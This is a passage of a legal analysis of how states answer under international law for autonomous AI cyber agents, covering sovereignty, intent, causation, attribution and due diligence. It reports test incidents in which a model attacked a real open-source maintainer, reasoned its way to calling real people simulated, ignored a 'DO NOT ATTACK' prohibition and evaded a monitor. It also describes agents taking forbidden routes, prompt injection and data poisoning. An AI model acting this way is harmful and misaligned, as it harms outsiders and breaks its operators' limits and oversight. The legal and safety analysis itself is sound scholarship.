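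Labelling a data centre as critical infrastructure could matter under both bases in Rule 4. Japan's position singles out critical infrastructure, and Canada considers disruption to essential services, so an attack that shut down an important data centre would be more likely to reach their thresholds. If a tax authority relied on an AI system in that data centre, disabling that system could also interfere with tax collection, even if a private company owned the building. But a harmless login has no such effects, even if the data centre is labelled critical.

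In a 2020 speech in UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal, an Israeli government lawyer pointed out that states may have legitimate interests in data they store abroad with cloud companies. Suppose state B keeps its population register in a data centre in state C, and state A deletes it. Any territorial effect is in C, but B can no longer issue passports. The governmental-functions basis gives B a claim even if the territorial basis does not.

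Model theft is harder to fit into either basis. A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission and may be able to remove its safeguards. The original keeps working, so there is no damage or loss of function. Kurosaki argues that stealing a model is worse than the theft of the personnel records because the thief takes the capability itself as well as information about it. The US government has treated advanced weights as important to national security. It introduced export controls on them in January 2025 but rescinded the rule that May.

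In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the material used to train a model so that it learns hidden behaviour, which may appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers have shown that an attacker could have poisoned parts of some major training datasets for as little as $60. A lawyer could argue that the model is defective from the moment of poisoning and has therefore lost some of its function, but the victim might be unable to prove this for months or years.

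Kurosaki sees a paradox in the United States and the UK wanting to protect their AI industries against the same quiet intrusions that their legal positions leave room for. If another state stole a British company's model weights, the UK could impose sanctions, but it would struggle to call the theft unlawful under international law, because it recognises no separate sovereignty rule and the theft would not coerce anyone. This is a good reason for both governments to reconsider their positions, though it would not by itself change the law.

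### What state B can claim

In version 1, state A's agent enters the electricity company's network and copies files. Under the African Union's position, this violates B's sovereignty as soon as the agent gets in, and France might agree. Under most other positions, it does not, because everything in the network still works. B may suspect that A is preparing a blackout, but an effects-based rule gives B no claim for what A might do later.

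States that use an effects test would disagree about Version 2, in which the agent also disables the billing servers for six hours. It resembles Costa Rica's example of a database that stops working as intended. Germany and Canada would probably consider it too minor, since customers still have electricity. B could not easily rely on the second basis either. Billing customers is a commercial activity, unless the bills also collect a government tax, and even then a six-hour delay would hardly obstruct the tax office.

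Version 3 differs because it leaves 40,000 homes without power for two hours, a loss of function in critical infrastructure that the public feels directly. Most states that accept a sovereignty rule would probably find a violation, although neither Germany nor New Zealand has said how much disruption is enough. The UK would find a violation only if the operation also amounted to prohibited intervention, which it probably does not.

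State A's cyber command ordered only a map of the network, but under Canada's position, unintended consequences count as well as intended ones. On that view, state B would not have to prove that anyone in state A intended the power outage.

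## Intent, mistake and causation when no human chose the act

In version 3 of the electricity company example, nobody in state A wanted the blackout. Whether that helps A depends on the rule state B relies on, because the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility contain no general requirement of fault. Some rules impose subjective responsibility, which requires intent or negligence, while others impose objective responsibility, which does not depend on fault.

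Most governments that have addressed the question hold that prohibited intervention requires intention, and lawyers agree that a threat of force does too. The law is less settled on whether violating sovereignty or the ban on using force requires it.

### Whether a use of force has to be intended

Suppose the blackout in version 3 lasted two weeks in winter, so that its effects were grave enough to count as force. Most writers on the subject would still say that A had not breached Article 2(4), because it did not intend to use force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, disagrees. Buchan points out that "intent" could mean three different things here, which lead to different results when an operation goes wrong.

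| What a breach might require | A means to use force on one site in B but hits another site in B | A means to use force against B but hits state C | A means only to spy on B but causes grave damage there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific intent to use force on that target | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Hostile intent towards that state | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| General intent to use force | Breach | Breach | No breach |
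| No intent, only foreseeable harm (Buchan's view) | Breach, if foreseeable | Breach, if foreseeable | Breach, if foreseeable |

Hostile intent is the most popular of these among scholars. It covers results that were virtually certain as well as those the state wanted, so commanders who knew an operation would black out a city could not defend themselves by saying they only wanted the city's files.

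Buchan's argument for objective responsibility has five premises:

1. The Articles leave the question of fault to each rule, and the text of Article 2(4) does not mention it.
2. The usual arguments for requiring hostile intent fail.
3. States' published positions on cyber operations do not require intention or negligence.
4. Requiring either would leave gaps in the ban on force, particularly for AI systems.
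5. Causation keeps responsibility within reasonable limits, because a state answers only for forcible effects that a reasonable state in its position would have expected.

The second premise is a reply to scholars such as Christian Henderson, Olivier Corten and Erin Pobjie. One of their arguments is that Article 2(4) grew out of the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", a phrase that implies a hostile purpose. Supporters of a hostile intent requirement also reason by analogy from intervention and threats of force, both of which require intention. Buchan answers that the Charter bans far more than war, and that coercion, threats and violence are different things with their own legal tests. His answer shows that the analogies do not settle the matter.

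The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which an American aircraft hit because the pilots had outdated maps. China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching Article 2(4), which supporters of hostile intent take as a sign that the article does not prohibit mistaken force. Buchan notes that China called the bombing an attack and a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", while Russia and Iraq said that it violated the Charter. These statements are weak evidence for either side because they were made in anger during an emergency debate.

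The third premise has better support. Australia and New Zealand count effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to "expected" effects. But they were describing which effects count towards the threshold of force, and may not have been thinking about accidents. The United States lists intent as one factor among several, without making it a condition.

For the fourth premise, Buchan gives the example of an AI system that is meant to defend only a state's own networks but malfunctions and attacks computers in another country. If the rule required intention or negligence, the victim state might have no claim under Article 2(4), even if the damage was severe. It would also have to prove what a foreign government was thinking, which the lawyer Ian Brownlie called "something of a chimera" in 1963.

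Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, sees a wider shift towards judging cyber operations by their effects and what was foreseeable, partly because an AI system's behaviour often cannot be traced to a human intention. Marques also relies on the "scale and effects" test from the Nicaragua judgment, but that test measures how serious an attack was and does not determine whether a mistake excuses it.

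Buchan's view fits the published cyber positions better than a requirement of hostile intent does, but it remains a minority view among scholars, and the ICJ has not decided the point.

### Unintended violations of sovereignty

In the EJIL: Talk! post on AI and sovereignty, van Benthem asks what follows if a state's defensive AI model interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. She treats it as an open question whether the obligation to respect sovereignty includes intent or any other mental element.

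Published positions point towards objective responsibility, at least for territorial violations. Most define a violation by its effects, the African Union defines it by unauthorised access, and Canada expressly includes unintended consequences. Objective responsibility also matches expectations on land. If a border patrol takes a wrong turn into a neighbouring country, its government normally apologises for the intrusion rather than denying it.

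The second basis, interference with governmental functions, is harder to apply without intent. An agent can interfere with a tax office by accident, for example by corrupting its database. It could also usurp a function, which sounds more deliberate, by copying files from a foreign server for a police investigation without any officer knowing that the server was abroad.

### How far causation stretches

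If intention is unnecessary, causation has to limit what a state is responsible for. Lawyers distinguish factual from legal causation. Factual causation usually means that the harm would not have happened but for the state's conduct. This is easy to show for an agent, since there would have been no blackout if A had not launched the agent.

The "but for" test can fail when several states act at once. If three states' agents each disable the same military communications system, and any one agent would have been enough, each state can say the harm would have happened anyway. Buchan accepts that the test would then clear all three. Some national courts use other tests to avoid this result, but there is little sign that international courts have adopted them.

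Legal causation excludes harm that is too remote. Courts and governments have used three standards:

- Directness, which Norway treats as an important factor, covers harm that follows closely from the act. It suits agents badly, because an agent may take hundreds of steps between receiving its instructions and causing a blackout.
- Proximity, the American standard, is looser but vague.
- Reasonable foreseeability asks what a reasonable state would have expected. Buchan prefers it because a government can apply it before launching an operation.

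A state's responsibility for what its autonomous agent does depends largely on how precisely the state must foresee the harm. State A would be responsible for nearly everything its agent did if it only had to foresee that the agent might do something damaging, but for almost nothing if it had to foresee that the agent would cut the power to these particular homes.

Buchan leans towards the first reading. If a state deploys an AI system without adequate training and testing, almost all the resulting effects count as foreseeable. Buchan applies this to software that is sent to copy data but decides for itself to delete files or shut down networks. Buchan describes such software as beyond current technology, but the 2026 incidents have made it a practical concern. Buchan argues that a state should not launch a system unless it is reasonably confident about what the system will do, and should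 be responsible for the forcible effects if it launches without that confidence.

This comes close to the negligence standard that Buchan rejects. The stated difference is that negligence excuses a state that took every reasonable precaution, while foreseeability does not. But in several of the article's examples, the harm is unforeseeable because of thorough testing. The two standards therefore differ only when a known risk remains despite good precautions. Buchan's example is a Stuxnet-type program that a technician accidentally releases from an isolated network. The state behind it is still responsible, because clandestine software can foreseeably escape even from careful operators.

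### The October 2026 investigations

What a reasonable state should expect depends partly on evidence about how agents behave. On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The two teams shared their findings.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the run from just before the model submitted the code. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The AISI researchers replaced misleading words in this summary, such as "persona" for a real person, and then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real.

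The researchers let the model continue from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information. A simulator generated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5's output began to state more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The model still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

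Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

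How often Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated depended on the information it had and how far it had got in the task. Even with all 16 additions, it did so more often as it worked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the original run, the agent reasoned that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Across the models, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

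The AISI team identified 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in about 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Another was the circular argument that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because the exercise had to have a solution. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to carry on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, but they knew little about how Anthropic trained the model.

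They also tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
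| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These percentages do not predict how the models would behave in real operations. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which may have made them behave better. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly held back when it ran into practical difficulties.

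Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines in depth the main run in which Mythos 5 went out of scope, then the other eight. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that no other model in either team's tests was as aggressive as Mythos 5. The two teams differ on whether newer models behave better because Anthropic trained them better or because they notice that they are in a test. Anthropic had reported in September that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, though it could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The AISI results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so a government should not assume that a newer model will behave as well in a real operation as it did in a test.

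### Four ways an agent can depart from the plan

An agent may do what its operators ordered but cause worse effects than they expected. Suppose A orders its agent to disable the electricity company's billing servers, and the company's prepaid meters turn out to depend on them, so thousands of homes lose power. A's planners could have foreseen this by asking an engineer how the meters worked, but the model's developer could not have known anything about them. The agent's autonomy makes little difference here, because human hackers who followed the same order would have caused the same blackout.

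The agent could also attack the wrong target, as some did in tests when a real organisation shared a fictional target's name. If A's agent did this to a company in state C, C would have no claim under the hostile intent theory, because A meant no harm to C. C would have a claim under Buchan's test if the damage was grave enough to count as force and the confusion was foreseeable. A's operators were best placed to prevent the mistake, since they chose how to identify the target.

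Third, the agent may pursue its goal by a forbidden route. Suppose A tells it to map the network without touching the control systems. The agent gets stuck, so it shuts down a substation to get an engineer to log in and reveal a password. A would say that it had expressly forbidden this. But the prohibition shows that A foresaw the danger, and the three runs that continued despite "DO NOT ATTACK" show that a written prohibition can fail. AISI acknowledges that operators would usually put such limits in the original instructions, where a model might follow them more reliably than in a summary.

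The model's developer is usually the first to learn, from training and testing records, that the model takes forbidden routes. Even AISI, a specialist tester, was surprised in July; The Record quotes it as saying that the agent's activity reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". By 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described the episode as one of several across the sector in which agents did things their operators had not intended. A government that could plausibly have claimed surprise in June 2026 would find it much harder to do so now.

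Finally, an adversary may redirect the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a file the agent reads. A's responsibility then depends on whether the interference was foreseeable. Marques argues that techniques such as data poisoning are so well documented that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation would break the chain of causation. Buchan takes a similar view, but would excuse a state whose system had been thoroughly tested and had resisted such attacks before. On both views, A would probably remain responsible if simple manipulation redirected its agent.

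The state that redirected the agent may also be responsible. If B's defenders planted instructions that sent A's agent into a hospital network in C, B would also have caused the damage. On Buchan's reasoning, B would be responsible for any foreseeable forcible effects, even though it was defending itself against A. If B only meant to disconnect the agent and could not have expected it to enter C's network, B would have a good defence.

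### Mistakes about the facts

The Articles on State Responsibility list six circumstances that can excuse an otherwise unlawful act, including consent, self-defence and necessity, but not mistake. A mistake about the facts therefore helps a state only if the rule it is accused of breaking makes the mistake relevant, for example by requiring intention.

If the rule requires hostile intent, an honest mistake about who owns a server can defeat the owner's claim. A foreseeability test allows that defence only if a reasonable state could have made the same mistake. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade would probably fail that test, because the embassy had moved in 1996 and the CIA reviewed the map in 1997 and 1998 without correcting the embassy's location.

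Other cases show how little courts have settled. When Cameroon took Nigeria to the ICJ in 1994 over the disputed Bakassi Peninsula, Nigeria argued that even if the land was not its own, it had made a "reasonable mistake". The Court held that the peninsula belonged to Cameroon but did not decide whether Nigeria had breached Article 2(4).

In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after the ship's air defence system misidentified the plane as a fighter jet. Iran said the attack was deliberate, but that even a mistake would have been grossly negligent and no less unlawful. Iran's emphasis on negligence fits a fault-based rule better than it fits Buchan's.

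A might also argue that the agent's behaviour was force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond A's control that made it impossible to obey the law. A state cannot use this excuse if it assumed the risk of the event. A would struggle to show that it had not assumed that risk when it sent an unsupervised agent into B's power network.

Agents also raise the question of whose mistake matters. Anthropic wrongly believed that its models were offline, whereas AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, and the model, not AISI, called real people simulated. A military command that made Anthropic's error could at least point to a human mistake, but one in AISI's position would have to rely on what the model had written.

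### Whether a model's "belief" could count

Under present law, an autonomous agent almost certainly could not itself hold the intent that a rule requires, because it is not an independent legal actor. The relevant intent is that of the people who chose the agent, gave it instructions and decided whether to let it continue.

A lawyer might object that this leaves nothing to examine when a state delegates the real decision to an agent. If the agent chose the substation, identified it as real and decided to shut it down, its reasoning would be the closest thing to an explanation of the act. International law could change to consider that reasoning, just as many national legal systems attribute intentions to companies.

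The October findings are a strong argument against letting a state use a model's belief as an excuse. It is unclear which statement would count as the belief, since Mythos 5 could answer that a person was real when questioned and then attack that person when it resumed the task. The errors were also biased towards completing the task, so if A could plead its agent's honest mistake, it would benefit from the defect that made the agent dangerous.

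The agent's written reasoning can still be evidence about the humans. If an officer reads in a log that the agent has reached a hospital, and does nothing, that inaction may show intention. If nobody reads the log, it is still evidence of what A could have found out, which matters under a foreseeability test.

### Neglect and escalation

The main objection to requiring intention is that it rewards states for not supervising their agents. A command that watches its agent approach the power controls must stop it or risk appearing to intend the blackout, while a command that never checks can truthfully deny intending it. Extending intention to virtually certain results does not solve the problem, because even Mythos 5's 60% rate in the simulated exercises would fall well short of virtual certainty.

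Even with automated monitoring, a state might not know what its agent was doing. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's bad reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

The opposing worry is that strict responsibility turns accidents into crises. If B's government announces that A has used force, the public may expect a military response. The American view makes this more dangerous, because it treats any illegal use of force as a possible ground for self-defence. Strict responsibility could also discourage A from admitting the accident, since that would mean admitting a breach of the UN Charter.

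These concerns are serious, but they apply more to how B responds than to whether A broke the law. Force in self-defence is rarely necessary against an accident that is already over. In the 2003 Oil Platforms case, the ICJ asked whether some of the incidents had been aimed specifically at the United States when it considered whether the country had suffered an armed attack. Intention could therefore matter to the right of self-defence even if Article 2(4) does not require it. China set a useful precedent in 1999 when it condemned the embassy bombing as unlawful without replying with force.

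The best approach is therefore to judge breaches of the ban on force and of the sovereignty rule by foreseeable effects, but to consider A's intention when deciding how B may respond. This gives A a reason to test and supervise its agents without allowing B to retaliate for every accident. It works less well if B cannot tell an accident from an attack, since B may have to decide how to respond before A has explained what happened.

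Scholars also disagree more broadly about whether existing law is enough. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls for rules on autonomous weapons that reach beyond individual human intent. Marques argues that AI does not create a legal vacuum, because states already answer for the foreseeable consequences of deploying it. Marques is more persuasive on force and sovereignty. But intervention requires intent, so an agent could disrupt another country's election without anyone having intervened in the legal sense. The victim state would then have to rely on the sovereignty rule.

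## Which state answers for an agent

A state is responsible for an act only if the act breaches one of the state's obligations and is legally attributable to the state. States act through people, so the rules of attribution identify whose conduct counts as the state's. An autonomous agent, rather than an official, may take the harmful step, and the people who launched the agent may work for a private company.

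### The routes to attribution

The rules are in Articles 4 to 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission (2007) published in its yearbook with a commentary on each. Five of these articles matter most for cyber agents, and the table applies those five to the blackout at the electricity company in state B.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Example |
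|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs | A's cyber command runs the agent |
| 5 | Other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A statute lets a company carry out cyber operations abroad, and the company runs the agent |
| 7 | Organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, if they act in an official capacity | An officer with orders only to map the network tells the agent to cut the power |
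| 8 | Private people or groups acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A's intelligence service tells a hacking group to cut the power |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | Hackers cut the power unasked, and A's government later takes over the operation as its own |

Under Article 7, a state bears the risk that its officials will misuse their position. In 1929 an arbitration commission held Mexico responsible for the killing of Jean-Baptiste Caire, a French national. Soldiers had tried to extort money from him, taken him to their barracks and later shot him. Nobody had ordered this, and a purely private crime would not have been attributable to Mexico, but the soldiers were in uniform and used army premises.

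Hackers do not wear uniforms, so official acts are harder to tell from private ones in a network. In a chapter of the Liivoja and Väljataga volume, Samuli Haataja imagines an official who secretly alters Stuxnet so that it also disrupts a competitor of the official's family business. The motive is private, but if the software communicates with servers that investigators already associate with the state, the victim will probably take it for an official operation.

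### An agent run by a military command

Attribution is simple when a military command runs the agent. The command is a state organ, so whatever it does with its tools is the state's conduct, whether a person or a program takes the last step. Haataja concludes this, as do Nayak, Malik and colleagues in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). In the electricity company example, all three versions are therefore attributable to A, including the blackout that nobody in A ordered.

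Haataja argues in the 2021 chapter that software cannot act contrary to its instructions because it can only follow its programming. That describes Stuxnet well, but this part of the reasoning is now outdated, since Mythos 5 sometimes ignored a written prohibition in AISI's tests.

A is still responsible for the agent's conduct. If the agent is a tool, the relevant conduct is the command's decision to launch it and leave it running. If the law treated the agent like a soldier, Article 7 would apply, under which a soldier who disobeys orders on duty still acts for the state. A also could not escape responsibility by giving its agents legal personality, an idea that a 2016 report to the European Parliament raised for advanced robots. As Haataja explains, an entity that depends completely on a state counts as its organ, whatever domestic law calls it.

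Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent is hijacked. Suppose state C seizes control of A's agent inside B's network and uses it to cut the power. The blackout is then C's conduct, much as if C's soldiers had stolen one of A's tanks and used it, though A is still responsible for putting the agent there. But suppose C only plants a misleading file, and the agent cuts the power while still pursuing the goal A gave it. A cannot easily disown the result, and C may be responsible as well. The Articles allow for more than one responsible state, but they were not written for software that an outsider can redirect with a paragraph of text.

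Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language to make responsibility for autonomous systems explicit, but their text could weaken the present law. Under it, a state would be responsible for harm its system caused within the limits of its authorisation. The state could avoid responsibility by proving both that the system scored above a threshold for meaningful human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed parameters. If A could prove both, it might avoid responsibility for the blackout in version 3. Article 7 has no such exception to attribution, because it covers unauthorised acts too.

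Autonomy makes it harder to hold individual commanders criminally responsible. In the *Blaškić* appeal, judges at the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the idea that knowing of any risk, however low, was enough to convict a commander for subordinates' crimes. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs. But a state can be responsible even if no court could convict any of its officers.

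### Contractors and effective control

Attribution becomes difficult when the people running the agent are outside the government. Under Article 8, their conduct is attributable to a state that instructed, directed or controlled them. Any one of these is enough, but control must meet a demanding test called effective control.

The test comes from the Nicaragua judgment. The United States had funded and armed the contras and helped select their targets and plan their operations. The International Court of Justice still did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because the contras could have committed them without American control. Nicaragua had to show that the United States controlled the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The Court confirmed this test in 2007, when it declined to attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia. It rejected the looser test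 of "overall control" over a group, which the Yugoslavia tribunal had used in 1999.

A strict test protects states from having to answer for every crime by a group they support, but it also gives them a reason to avoid close involvement in the group's operations. The Tallinn Manual says that a state has effective control of a cyber operation if it determines how the operation is carried out, which includes being able to start its component activities and order them to stop. Giving hackers malware is not enough to establish effective control. Proving greater involvement usually requires private messages, contracts or witnesses that victims seldom have access to.

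On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind a scanning platform and a relay for disguising traffic. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that a contractor group built the platform and relay while working for a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its armed forces. The targets included NASA and the US Senate. This is good evidence of a commercial relationship, but a contractor might break in first and look for a buyer afterwards. To attribute a particular intrusion to China under Article 8, a lawyer would have to show that a Chinese agency ordered it or controlled how it was done.

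Instructions may be easier to prove than control, but lawyers disagree about how specific they must be. In 2007 the Court required instructions for each operation in which a violation occurred. James Crawford, who guided the Articles through the International Law Commission, thought that a state giving open-ended instructions could also be responsible for acts incidental to the task.

This matters for agents because contractors will often give them broad goals. Suppose A hires a company to map B's electricity network, and the company's agent cuts the power. If the company's conduct is attributable to A only under Article 8, Article 7 does not apply, and A answers for unauthorised acts that were incidental to the job but not for those clearly beyond it. If the agent cut the power so that an engineer would log in and reveal a password, the blackout served the mapping task and is probably attributable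 to A. If the company used the agent to steal a competitor's files, the theft is not attributable to A.

The incidental-act test suits agents fairly well, because their worst out-of-scope actions have mostly been attempts to complete the task. A would still be better off legally using a contractor than its own command, because B would have to prove both that A instructed the contractor and that those instructions were linked to the blackout.

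If the contractor launches an agent and leaves it alone, nobody controls its individual steps, so it is less clear how the effective control test applies. Haataja argues that a state remains responsible for the effects if it had effective control of the contractor when the contractor programmed and deployed the software. This is the better view, since a state could otherwise avoid responsibility under Article 8 by hiring a contractor who leaves the agent unsupervised. But it means that the contractor holds the crucial evidence, and B is unlikely to obtain it.

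### Rented models, criminals and later adoption

Renting a model does not change who is responsible. The conduct of the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025 could be attributable to China if the hackers were part of a state organ or, under Article 8, acted on China's instructions or under its direction or control. It would not be attributable to the United States merely because an American company supplied the model. If Anthropic's engineers had knowingly run the operation on a state's instructions, they would have been contractors, and their conduct could be attributable to that state.

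Criminals are usually outside all five Articles. A government does not make a ransomware gang's attacks its own just by tolerating or praising the gang. Agents may make links between states and gangs harder to find, because investigators often look for training, money and technical help, and a gang with a capable agent may need less of all three.

Under Article 11, a private act can become the state's own after the fact if the state adopts it. In November 1979, students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The ICJ did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, but it held that the continuing occupation became an act of the Iranian state once its leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages. Ordinary approval is not enough. Writers whom Haataja cites think that even American officials' remarks to journalists about Stuxnet would not have counted as adoption,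 because adoption has to be clear and come from the highest levels of government.

### The UK institute's agents

The AI Security Institute's tests are the clearest known example of a government body's agents accidentally acting against outsiders. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Article 4 covers every part of government, including research bodies, so the agents' acts are very probably attributable to the United Kingdom.

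AISI's description of the acts as "unsanctioned" does not affect attribution, because its staff launched the agents as part of their official work and deliberately connected them to the internet. AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary. Even a clear prohibition would not have helped the UK avoid attribution.

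A foreign state would still have to show that the UK breached an obligation towards it, which requires knowing where the affected people or systems were. AISI's *Incident Report* names GitHub and mentions "other affected parties", but does not name their countries. SC Media identifies the open-source project as myNetwork. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* says that an agent signed a message with a Danish name to seem more credible to a Danish-speaking maintainer, but the maintainer's language does not establish where they were.

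Even if the maintainer lived in Denmark, the Danish government would have a weak case. The maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm, so under an effects-based view of sovereignty there was probably no violation. The African Union's stricter view depends on unauthorised access to a computer in the state's territory, and sending messages through a public website does not obviously qualify. The acts are probably attributable to the UK, but these facts do not establish a British breach against any other state.

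### Due diligence

The Australian break-in is different because OpenAI is a private company. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a government told it to enter the Medicare portal or gave it governmental authority. The break-in is therefore not attributable to the United States. Selling models to government agencies would not change this, since OpenAI was doing its own research.

Australia would instead have to look at what the American government did or failed to do. The duty of due diligence requires a state to take feasible steps against serious harm to other states from its territory. It does not make the state responsible for the private act itself, only for failing to take those steps.

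The leading case is again Corfu Channel. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. Britain later swept the channel for mines, which the same judgment found unlawful. The ICJ never established who laid the mines. It held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and did not warn the ships. The Court stressed that a state does not automatically know everything that happens in its territory. But a victim cannot easily collect evidence there, so the Court let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by inference.

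The duty has three main elements:

- Knowledge. The state knows about the harmful activity. Many supporters of the duty, including the Netherlands, also cover a state that should have known.
- Serious harm. The activity affects another state's rights and has serious consequences for it. The Tallinn Manual does not require physical damage, but mere inconvenience is not enough.
- Feasible measures. The state fails to do what it reasonably could. A rich state with a large cyber agency must usually do more than a poor one, and a state that tries properly but fails has not breached the duty.

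Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the African Union say it does. In positions published in 2020 and 2021, the United States, the UK, Israel and New Zealand did not accept that customary law contains such a rule. They mostly object that too few states have acted as though they were legally bound. The UK also points out that UN members listed a very similar commitment among their voluntary norms.

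This last argument is not very strong, because the same list includes respecting human rights online, which is certainly a legal duty. The Corfu Channel judgment also stated the duty of due diligence in general terms, without confining it to the sea. Treating due diligence as binding is therefore more convincing, but what it requires for computer networks has not been worked out in much detail because governments have seldom invoked it.

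The United States does not accept the rule, and even if it did, Australia would probably struggle to prove a breach. OpenAI itself discovered the break-in only in August. A company's knowledge does not automatically count as its government's, and the published accounts do not show when American officials learned of the break-in. The harm also looks too limited to establish a breach, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had obtained personal information or maintained access.

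The attack had ended by the time OpenAI discovered the break-in, but the portal was still vulnerable. If American officials had learned about the vulnerability in August and kept quiet until September, Australia could have compared their silence with Albania's failure to warn the British ships. A warning would clearly have been feasible, since it takes almost no effort.

### What a host state must know and do

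On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further disclosure by OpenAI. The American government can hardly deny knowing that developers' agents sometimes break into foreign systems. But knowing about a general risk is different from knowing about a particular attack, and most of the Tallinn experts thought the duty did not require states to prevent attacks that were only hypothetical.

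Environmental law is more demanding. In the 2010 Pulp Mills case, about a factory on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ said that due diligence includes adopting suitable rules and supervising both public and private operators. Applied to AI, this standard would require a state that hosts developers to regulate dangerous tests before anything goes wrong. The standard makes sense for an activity with a known pattern of accidents, but few governments have endorsed it for computer networks. The UN's experts said in 2021 that states are not expected under the voluntary norm to monitor everything on their networks.

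What a government could realistically know and do also depends on what it hosts:

| What is in the state's territory | How the government might find out about an attack | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| A developer testing its own agents | The developer reports an incident, or a foreign government complains | Order the test to stop, secure the logs and warn the victim |
| A developer renting its model to others | The developer detects misuse | Have the account closed and trace the customer |
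| A data centre renting out machines | A complaint identifies a machine or customer | Have the machine disconnected, with its contents preserved |
| A server that an agent only passes through | A foreign government sends technical details | Alert the owner and have the server cleaned |

If a data centre's customer downloads an open-weight model and runs an agent on a rented machine, the operator may see only a heavy workload and encrypted traffic. It would be unreasonable to infer that the host state knew about an attack just because the machine was on its territory. Once another state identifies the machine in a complaint, however, the host state can usually have it disconnected, and ignoring the complaint would be hard to excuse.

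Under the Dutch position, the Netherlands could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack even if nobody had established that a state was behind it. A victim can therefore act once it knows where the servers are, while still trying to identify the attacker.

A knowledge requirement gives governments a reason not to ask developers to report accidents, since they will then know less about them. The "should have known" standard reduces this problem, particularly after a series of public disclosures. A host state that wants to meet its duty should therefore require developers to report break-ins quickly and should have an office that can pass the warning on. Otherwise it relies on companies to decide whom to tell and when.

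### Finding out who ran the agent

The legal rules above assume that somebody has worked out what happened. Technical attribution is the investigation that links an operation to particular machines, accounts and people. Malik and colleagues divide the wider task into identifying whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. They would require a documented authorisation record to establish who deployed the system, but the law of state responsibility does not. B does not need to find the signed order if it can prove that A's cyber command ran the agent.

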